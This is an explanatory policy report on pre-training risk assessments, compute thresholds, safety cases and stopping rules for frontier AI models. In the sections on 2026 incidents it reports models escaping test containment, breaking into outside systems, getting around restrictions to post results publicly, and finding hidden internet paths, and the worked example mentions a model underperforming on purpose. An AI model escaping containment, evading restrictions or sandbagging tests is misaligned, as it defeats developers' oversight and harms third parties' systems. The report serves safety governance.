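# Mandatory pre-training safety assessments and public disclosure of harm testing for frontier AI models

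## What do the terms mean, and when can the law step in?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Such models can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. There are few of these companies, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments worry that frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could escape their developers' control. One proposed remedy would require developers to assess a model's risks before training begins. Another would require them to publish how they tested the model for harm and what they found.

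The word "pre-training" has two meanings. To an engineer, pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. But a pre-training assessment is one that the developer completes before any training starts. Confusing the two could move a legal deadline by months. Writers can distinguish them by using "pretraining" for the stage and "pre-training" for the time before it, but many do not. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the hyphenated spelling for the stage, as does the passage it quotes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

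### The life of a frontier model

Before the final training run of a frontier model, the developer picks a design, gathers data, reserves chips and runs many smaller experiments to find a training recipe that works. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The research group Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. Because these experiments also involve training small models, a legal rule that applies "before training" has to specify which run it means.

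In the next stage, pretraining, the model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It makes predictions as it works through its data, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of a run of 10^25 arithmetic operations at tens of millions of dollars in 2025, and the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions.

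Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. Anyone assessing a model before training therefore has to forecast the effect of techniques the developer may not have chosen yet.

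The developer's own staff often use the model before anyone else does, for instance to write code or help with research on the next model. Internal use carries risks even if no customer ever uses the model. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). In US laws and bills, catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of mass casualties (more than 50 or 100 people, depending on the text) or more than $1 billion in damage.

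Deployment makes the model available to people outside the company. Later updates can change its legal status, because California also counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer releases a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the model crosses California's threshold of 10^26 after its release.

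### Training compute as a legal trigger

That count of operations is the model's training compute. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which add or multiply numbers with decimal points. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At the same speed, 10^26 operations would take 53,000 such chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed. Some rules have used both the total number of operations and the speed of the hardware. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also made cloud companies report on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second.

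Lawmakers like training compute mainly because a developer can estimate it from its plans, before there is a model to test or users to count. Heim and Koessler add that the number is easy to calculate, and that a cloud company could confirm it without learning the developer's trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Compute is linked to danger through scaling laws, the regular pattern in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if it is misused or if it pursues aims its developer never intended.

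Each step in that chain is only approximate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that it should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler want to use it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A more direct measure of risk would then determine the safeguards. One example is a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a developer must do more.

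Current law uses two main thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Office can also designate models below that threshold, and the European Commission is reviewing the figure. US state laws mostly use 10^26 FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 paper by the Washington think tank CSIS comparing nine sets of rules, traces that figure to Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked.

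Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use to train a model, so counts of the models above these thresholds rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. By May 2026, CSIS reports, Epoch's data showed three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10^26, is the highest so far, according to Our World in Data. At least four models are therefore above 10^26, and the true number is very probably higher, because about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

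Far more models have reached the 10^25 threshold. An Epoch AI list that stops in mid-2025 contains 33 public models at or above it, plus 22 that the researchers could not rule out. CSIS counted only about eighteen a year later, most likely because Epoch's list includes speculative estimates. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months. Several dozen models above 10^25 is a safe estimate for the end of 2026. The plausible range for 10^26 is wide. In 2025, Epoch forecast about 30 models by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80.

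These numbers are rough estimates. When Epoch infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25 in the mid-2025 list and above 10^26 in the later count.

A rare disclosure in December 2026 suggested that the higher line, 10^26 FLOP, misses many of the models it was meant to cover. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, as the forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for many of the recent gains. He also said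 that Anthropic, which has its own models at stake, had been recommending a line of 10^25 since June. His statement leaves open the possibility that the company's largest models exceeded 10^26.

Developers can also use less compute to train a model and more to run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model that answers in a single pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a given ability, while one that samples many answers or reasons at length might need only 10^24. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one counts the compute used to run a model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing rule comes with an independent technical means of verifying the compute that a developer reports. Heim and Koessler argued that outsiders could check the number in principle, but for now regulators largely rely on what developers report.

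### Assessment, testing, audit and report

Once a law covers a model, the developer may have several obligations, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. More than one may apply to the same concern, such as the concern that a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen.

A risk assessment is a judgement about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. To assess biological risk, for example, a developer might weigh the model's knowledge of biology against the difficulty of the laboratory work and the strength of the safeguards. The developer can make this assessment at any time, including before the model exists.

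Harm testing means taking measurements on a model. Testers might give hundreds of biology problems to a version with its safeguards removed to learn what it can do, then try to get the same help from the version meant for the public to learn whether the safeguards hold. This work takes time, and Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code of Practice, which offers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. The tests also require an existing model, so before training, a developer can test only earlier or smaller models and infer from the results what the new one might do.

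An audit checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept honest records and acted on the results. Many developers make these promises in a safety framework, a standing document on how they assess and limit severe risks. A company with a dangerous model could still pass an audit if its framework were weak enough. Policy writing often doesn't distinguish auditing from testing. CSIS, for example, refers to California's optional clause on outside experts as third-party evaluation in one sentence and third-party auditing in another.

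A model report is the published account of one model's risk assessment and testing. Companies usually call it a system card or a model card. California requires a version called a transparency report before deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists its contents, including summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Readers rely on the developer to choose what goes into these summaries.

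### From notice to approval

The law can require any of these things, and the requirements differ in how much control they take from the developer. The mildest is to notify an authority that a large model is coming. EU developers must do so within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, so the duty can arise before training begins. California's law covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model at the 10^26 scale, so a newcomer still planning its first such model has no duties under it.

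A duty to assess goes further because the company must carry out the assessment, though it may keep the result private. A duty to report requires the company to give the result to a regulator, as with California's summaries on internal use. Publication makes the result available to researchers, journalists and competitors. Outside checking means someone other than the developer examines the model or the company. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The strictest requirement is an approval gate, a point that the developer may not pass without a regulator's permission.

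The order is rough, because a confidential report to a regulator can contain far more than a heavily redacted public one. A law may combine several duties or skip some, and each duty can apply at different stages of a model's life. The table gives one possible form of each duty, and many of its cells describe options that no legislature has adopted.

| Duty | Before training | Before internal use | Before deployment |
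|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Declare the planned run and its compute | Declare that staff will start using the model | Declare the release date |
| Assess | Forecast risks from plans and earlier models | Judge the risks of use by staff and internal systems | Judge the risks of public use, with full test results |
| Report to a regulator | File the forecast | File a summary of internal risks | File test results and the case for release |
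| Publish | Post the forecast, with redactions | Post an account of planned internal use | Post the model report |
| Submit to outside checking | Experts review the plans and forecast | Independent evaluators test the new model | Independent evaluators test the model and its safeguards |
| Obtain approval | Licence to start the run | Permission for staff to use the model | Permission to release |

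The earlier a legal duty applies, the less it costs the company to change course, but the less anyone knows about the model. A regulator who waits until deployment gets real test results, but by then the developer has paid for training and its staff may have been using the model for some time.

Lawmakers have mostly kept to the milder duties. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law (Singer and colleagues, 2026), explains this as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench the wrong policy and acting too late leaves people exposed. California responded by requiring companies to disclose what they know and letting public bodies verify it, so that later laws can draw on more evidence. Approval requirements have had some support. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered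 a government review before release in spring 2026, but the order it issued in June only set up voluntary access for federal testers.

Proposed international treaties go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which name compute limits. Two would require licensing or monitoring of training runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27. GPT-6 Astra is currently estimated to be within about 6 percent of that upper limit. The strictest proposal would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would rule out new runs as large as those used for any model now over the EU's threshold. All four would use compute alone to decide whether some training may go ahead, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against.

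## What would a pre-training assessment require?

In a pre-training assessment, a developer sets out what its next model might be able to do, what harm could follow and what the company will do about it. The main reason to require this before training is that a model can cause harm before the public uses it. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could damage the company systems it works on. A model under test can also break into other people's computers, as happened several times in 2026.

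### Harm before release

The best-known case occurred in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI, reports that 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model that work on their own) took part in the attack. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible, so a duty that began at deployment would never have applied to it.

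Other developers reported similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. Meta also disclosed a case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

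OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice since July. It first suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have been offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half more hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided to abandon that model and start a fresh run.

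Using a model for ordinary work inside a company can be risky too. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal use matters because these models can often reach training systems, security controls and the weights of other models. Outsiders also rarely examine them, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters.

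Theft is a different danger because it takes the model out of the developer's control. A thief could remove the safety training and run the model without monitoring. An unreleased model is often more capable than a released one, so its theft could do more damage, though Delaney and colleagues doubt that it is easier to steal.

### Would later checks be enough?

None of these incidents shows that anyone had to act before training began. In each one, the model already existed, and someone had given it tools and a task. During pretraining a model only predicts its data. It starts to act on other systems in reinforcement learning, in tests and in internal use. A developer that checked its safeguards before each of those steps could, in principle, have prevented the incidents without a written assessment before pretraining. Delaney and colleagues propose requiring a risk report at one of these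 later points, whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this view with the company's own experience. During limited, monitored use by staff, a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. In one case it got around its restrictions and posted results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish, and then restored limited use. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A forecast written before training would presumably miss even more than such tests do.

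A developer that relies on monitored use learns of a failure only when it happens, and by then it may involve other people's systems. Some precautions also cost far less before a run than in the middle of one. A company that decides after pretraining to remove hazardous material from its data has to train the model again. Secure research systems take time to build, and OpenAI had to rebuild its own while its research was under way. In its August account, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays". Many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next model, had yet to move to the new systems.

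Commercial pressure is another reason to settle the rules early. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about weak security months before the incidents. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). A company will find its stopping rules harder to relax near a release date if it wrote them down before spending money on training.

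The 2026 evidence therefore most directly supports a check just before reinforcement learning and before any test that gives the model tools. The argument for an earlier document is that a developer can settle data, security and stopping rules in advance, then revise them as the model develops.

### What the developer has to forecast

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes one of the clearest proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield expects an assessment to contain evidence of the model's likely capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. The incidents of 2026 suggest that an assessment should cover more than this.

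A pre-training assessment begins with a description of the run: the planned training compute, the size of the model, the sources of data, the chips and their location, and the dates. The description should cover post-training as well as pretraining. The developer should also state in advance how large a change would require a new assessment, because the original would no longer describe the model being built if the developer later doubled the amount of reinforcement learning, for example.

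The developer forecasts the model's capabilities from smaller models trained with the same recipe and from its own earlier models. To be useful, the forecast has to give a range of expected scores on named tests, because a claim that the model will be "more capable" can't be checked against the results. Such forecasts are often wrong, and the width of the range shows how uncertain the developer is.

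A threat model explains, step by step, how an ability could lead to harm. For a biological weapon, it would describe the attacker, the steps where the attacker would need help, and the obstacles that would remain even with a very capable model. Delaney and colleagues divide risks inside the company into harm that a model causes on its own initiative and harm by employees or contractors, and ask about means, motive and opportunity for each.

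Their scheme also shows that, before training, a developer can only estimate the model's means and has almost no evidence about motive, apart from how earlier models behaved when they had a chance to cheat. But the developer controls opportunity by deciding what the model can reach, who may use it and who monitors it. An early assessment can be most definite about these decisions, which were also the ones that went wrong in July and September.

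Each threat model needs a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company must have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after determining, on 7 August 2026, that the model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. If the company had asked before training which thresholds Astra might reach, it could have prepared the monitoring and the secure systems in advance.

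Developers can limit some dangerous abilities before they develop by choosing what goes into the training data. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. One likely reason is that a model trained to program well can work out much of what it would have learned from the removed material.

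Filtering may work better for knowledge that a model cannot easily derive from other subjects, but a developer shouldn't assume so. The developer should record in the assessment what it removed, how it searched for the material and how it will measure the effect. Companies that plan to publish their weights have the most to gain from filtering, because users can remove safeguards added later.

Reinforcement learning raises a different data problem because the model learns from automatically scored exercises, and a badly designed exercise can reward it for cheating. OpenAI published guidelines for such runs in September 2026. The guidelines call for automated and human review of the training data, and for AI agents that look for faulty exercises and repair them, according to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

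### Security, containment and stopping rules

A developer that wants to protect its model weights from theft has to decide which thieves it expects to stop. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the research organisation RAND. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and its own insiders, but stopping states requires a higher level. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached SL3 in 2024. A developer could plan to raise its security during the training run, since a half-trained model is worth less to a thief than a finished one. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report their defences against insiders to regulators confidentially, because a published description could help a malicious employee.

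Containment keeps the model within the systems the developer has chosen. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. A prudent plan therefore doesn't rely on the model behaving well. Since October, OpenAI has described how it used its strongest existing models to attack its own containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Any developer with a capable earlier model could run the same test before training starts and include the results in its assessment. However, the new model may be better at escaping than the model used in the test.

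The next part is a schedule of tests on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Developers already do some of this testing. The policies that METR, an independent evaluator, compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. A good schedule specifies the tests, the amount of compute between them, who will run them and whether training continues during testing. Testing can

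be risky, as the July incident showed, so each test needs a secure environment. A law that required more frequent tests without requiring secure environments could make an escape more likely.

Stopping conditions define which results will halt the run. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the 20 September run, because someone acknowledged the alert. A condition based on what the model has done is safer, and by November OpenAI had added one that automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

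Any such rule depends on a working switch to pause the run, so the developer should test it beforehand and report the result in the assessment. The assessment should also list what the company must fix before resuming. Otherwise, a pause could end as soon as people lose patience. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

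### Who signs and who reviews

A stopping condition is of little use if nobody has the authority to apply it. The assessment should therefore name the people who accept the risk and anyone who can overrule them. OpenAI's guidelines are fairly thorough on this point, by 卜's account. One senior leader is responsible for each run's safety documents and for the response to any incident, and this counts in the leader's performance review. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

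Company employees carry out these checks, and the early warnings at OpenAI also came from employees. The Straits Times reports that independent researchers also found several security flaws, and that OpenAI at first dismissed them. Under the September guidelines, auditors are to have enough access to confirm the claims in the safety documents. Before training, outside reviewers have no model to test, but they can attack the containment, inspect the filtered data, question the forecast and check that the shutdown works.

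### From notification to permission

Belfield would introduce these duties gradually. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government that it was planning a frontier training run. As models became more capable and the risks rose, the regulator would start to require a risk assessment before the run, and independent assessors would comment on it or auditors would carry it out. Eventually the regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Those runs would not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough.

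These steps are only the first of Belfield's four phases. The others deal with security, data centres and release, and each also moves from gathering information to imposing control. For example, companies would first report the largest data centres, then give auditors anonymised records of how the chips are used, and later admit inspectors. Governments could enforce the scheme by refusing large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that do not take part.

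The gradual approach would let a regulator learn from early notices before it has to judge a full assessment, and let developers find out which questions they can answer. Other lawmakers have tried to move faster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required from the outset a written safety plan before training, and the EU's rules also cover development.

Belfield expected the burden to be small because only a few companies could afford a frontier run, they would start one or two a year, and they already planned such runs carefully. That description is now dated. OpenAI's August account describes many separate training and testing jobs, which the company had to clear one at a time before restarting them, and it is no longer obvious which of them would count as "the run".

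The proposal also assumes that compute indicates how dangerous a model is, and Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if better algorithms let developers reach the frontier with less compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that this is already happening. A lower threshold, or one that covered every large run by a leading developer, would solve much of this problem, and the order of the steps would still make sense.

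### Safety cases for training

For the assessment, Belfield suggests a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. The idea comes from Geoffrey Irving's 2024 account of safety cases for the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Nuclear power plant operators have long had to write safety cases. AISI defines one as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular "training or deployment context". The mention of training matters because many definitions leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for instance, describes an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy.

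Unlike a checklist, a safety case connects each piece of evidence to a conclusion. A developer might support the main claim that its model will not affect outside systems during training with three smaller claims: the network blocks outside connections, the monitors notice any that get through, and the shutdown works quickly. Each one needs evidence, such as the result of a simulated escape. A reviewer can then see where the argument might fail. At OpenAI on 20 September, the claim about monitoring held, but the claims about blocking connections and shutting down quickly failed.

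In Irving's account, a safety case needs evidence that supports its claim directly, including experiments, mathematical arguments and facts about how the company works. It also needs evidence from failed attempts to prove the claim wrong. Attackers' failure to defeat a safeguard counts in the safeguard's favour only if they were capable and had good reason to try, so the safety case has to include evidence about the attackers too.

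*Safety Cases* (2024) describes four general kinds of argument for safety. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. For far more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Before training, a claim of inability rests on a forecast of the model's capabilities, and trustworthiness is nearly impossible to show because the model doesn't exist yet. Control is the most promising argument at this stage because the developer can build the controls first and test them on an older model.

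In 2024 AISI considered it impossible to write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those that existed then. Methods for measuring and limiting the risks still depended on unanswered research questions, and experts disagreed about basic matters such as whether a capable model would try to defeat its own safeguards. AISI proposed to write sketches in the meantime, which would set out an argument in detail and mark the gaps. A regulator that demanded a complete case for every new model might therefore receive confident documents with little evidence to support them. It could instead ask for a sketch that identifies what is missing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage developers to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

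Two years later, at least one company, OpenAI, has put the idea into practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that models now need one review before staff can use them and another before release.

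These documents come close to a pre-training assessment, but they concentrate on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and the largest decisions about data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, applies its risk assessment to deployed models and, in some cases, to internal use. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate".

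### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, plans to train a model with 10^12 active parameters, the ones used for each piece of text, on 10^14 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for every token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Pretraining therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^26 operations. Larkspur expects reinforcement learning to add 3 × 10^26, for a total of 9 × 10^26, slightly below the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

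The company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second in practice, or 10^20 per second together. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds (11.6 days), and the full run takes 104 days. An outside reviewer can check that the declared compute is consistent with the chips and the dates.

Larkspur's main threat model is a cyberattack, either by the model itself during training or by someone using a stolen copy. Larkspur measures the share of attacks that the model completes without help on a simulated company network. If that share exceeds the capability threshold of 50 percent, training may continue only under stronger containment and better protection of the weights. Larkspur will test the model at 10^26 operations and at each doubling after that, which gives four checkpoints. The forecasts, also invented, come from smaller models.

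| Training compute | Day | Stage | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^26 | 12 | Pretraining | 5–15% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 23 | Pretraining | 10–25% |
| 4 × 10^26 | 46 | Pretraining | 20–40% |
| 8 × 10^26 | 93 | Reinforcement learning | 35–60% |

Larkspur can see two problems with this timetable before the run starts. First, the forecast for day 93 extends past the 50 percent threshold, so the model might cross it during reinforcement learning. Larkspur must therefore have the stronger protections working by day 69, when that stage begins. Second, the doubling rule schedules no test between the middle of pretraining and the fourth test, when the model will already be two thirds of the way through reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns to act. Larkspur adds a test on day 69 and another at the end, before any employee may use the model.

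The company also has to decide whether to keep training while the testers work. A model that has only been pretrained follows instructions poorly, so the testers first have to fine-tune a copy for the tasks, and each round takes five days. If training continues, it will use another 4.3 × 10^25 operations before the results arrive. Pausing for all six rounds would add 30 days to a 104-day run. Larkspur continues training during the first two rounds, when it expects scores far below the threshold, and pauses for the other four.

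The assessment sets three conditions for stopping the training run. The run halts at once if the model contacts any system outside its environment. It halts if the score reaches 50 percent and the stronger protections have not passed their own test. It also halts if a score is above the forecast range, regardless of the threshold, because the plan for the rest of the run relies on that forecast. The chief scientist and the head of safety must sign before training can restart, and an outside reviewer sees their reasons.

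On day 46 the model completes 45 percent of the attacks. That is below the 50 percent threshold, so a company with only that rule would continue training to day 69. But the forecast for day 46 went no higher than 40 percent, so Larkspur keeps the run on hold. Its staff revise the forecast and conclude that the model will probably cross the threshold before pretraining ends. The two signatories let the run continue only after staff have installed the stronger protections, attacked them with an older model and tested the shutdown.

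If the model had scored 8 percent that day instead, Larkspur would have repeated the test with a new team before relying on the lower score. The model might have been weaker than expected, but the testers might also have failed to bring out its ability, or the model might have underperformed on purpose.

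## How much can be predicted before training?

Larkspur based its forecasts on smaller models, and by day 46 one of those forecasts had already failed. The main technical objection to pre-training assessments, that such failures are unavoidable because nobody can test a model that does not exist, is about half right. Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a new model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do, which is what matters for catastrophic risk.

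### How a scaling law works

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30. The average over a long text is the model's loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

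A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as training grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and the number of parameters, a result that the podcast CoRecursive discusses. Both later co-founded Anthropic. One simple form of the law is:

L(C) = E + A × (C / C₀)^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is the compute of a reference run. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A is the gap between the reference run's loss and E, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. Engineers train several small models, find the values of E, A and α that best fit the results, and then put the compute of the large run into the formula.

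Suppose Larkspur trains three small models. The numbers here are invented.

| Pretraining compute | Loss | How Larkspur knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.30 | Measured |
| 10^22 | 0.90 | Measured |
| 10^24 | 0.70 | Measured |
| 10^26 | 0.60 | Forecast |
| 6 × 10^26 | 0.58 | Forecast |

Loss falls by 0.40 over the first hundredfold increase in compute and by 0.20 over the second. If the drop keeps halving, a third hundredfold increase will lower loss by 0.10, and loss will approach a floor of 0.50. In the formula, E is 0.50, A is 0.40 for a reference run of 10^22, and α is 0.15, because 100^(−0.15) is about one half. The small runs together need less than 0.2 percent of the compute Larkspur plans to use for pretraining.

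With so few runs, a small error in one of them can change the prediction. If the third model had a loss of 0.71 instead of 0.70, the same method would give a floor of 0.54 and a predicted loss of 0.62 at 10^26. Real developers train more small models than this, partly to reduce this problem.

The method has worked on a frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss that the company made shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The forecast closely matched the result. But a scaling law holds only for one recipe, so a developer that changes its data or the model's design needs new small runs. The law also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out Larkspur's 3 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning.

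### Why loss is a poor guide to danger

A developer who could forecast a model's loss perfectly would still have to work out what the model will do. Steady progress on the steps of a task can produce a sudden rise in how often the model completes the whole task. For example, an attack on a computer network might take 20 steps and fail if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes about 1 percent of its attacks. At 90 percent it completes 12 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 82 percent.

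Loss can also fall without changing what a model gets right. If the model's probability for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question rises from 60 to 90 percent, its loss on that answer drops from 0.51 to 0.11, but it chooses the correct answer in both cases.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. It argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these sudden improvements came from how the tests were scored. An exact-match test, for example, gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size.

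Later work did not fully support the mirage argument. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024) predicted some jumps by fine-tuning small models on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could tell whether a model with up to four times the compute would have it. Smooth scoring is useful to forecasters, who should measure the individual steps of an attack as well as the whole, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself because a real attack either succeeds or fails.

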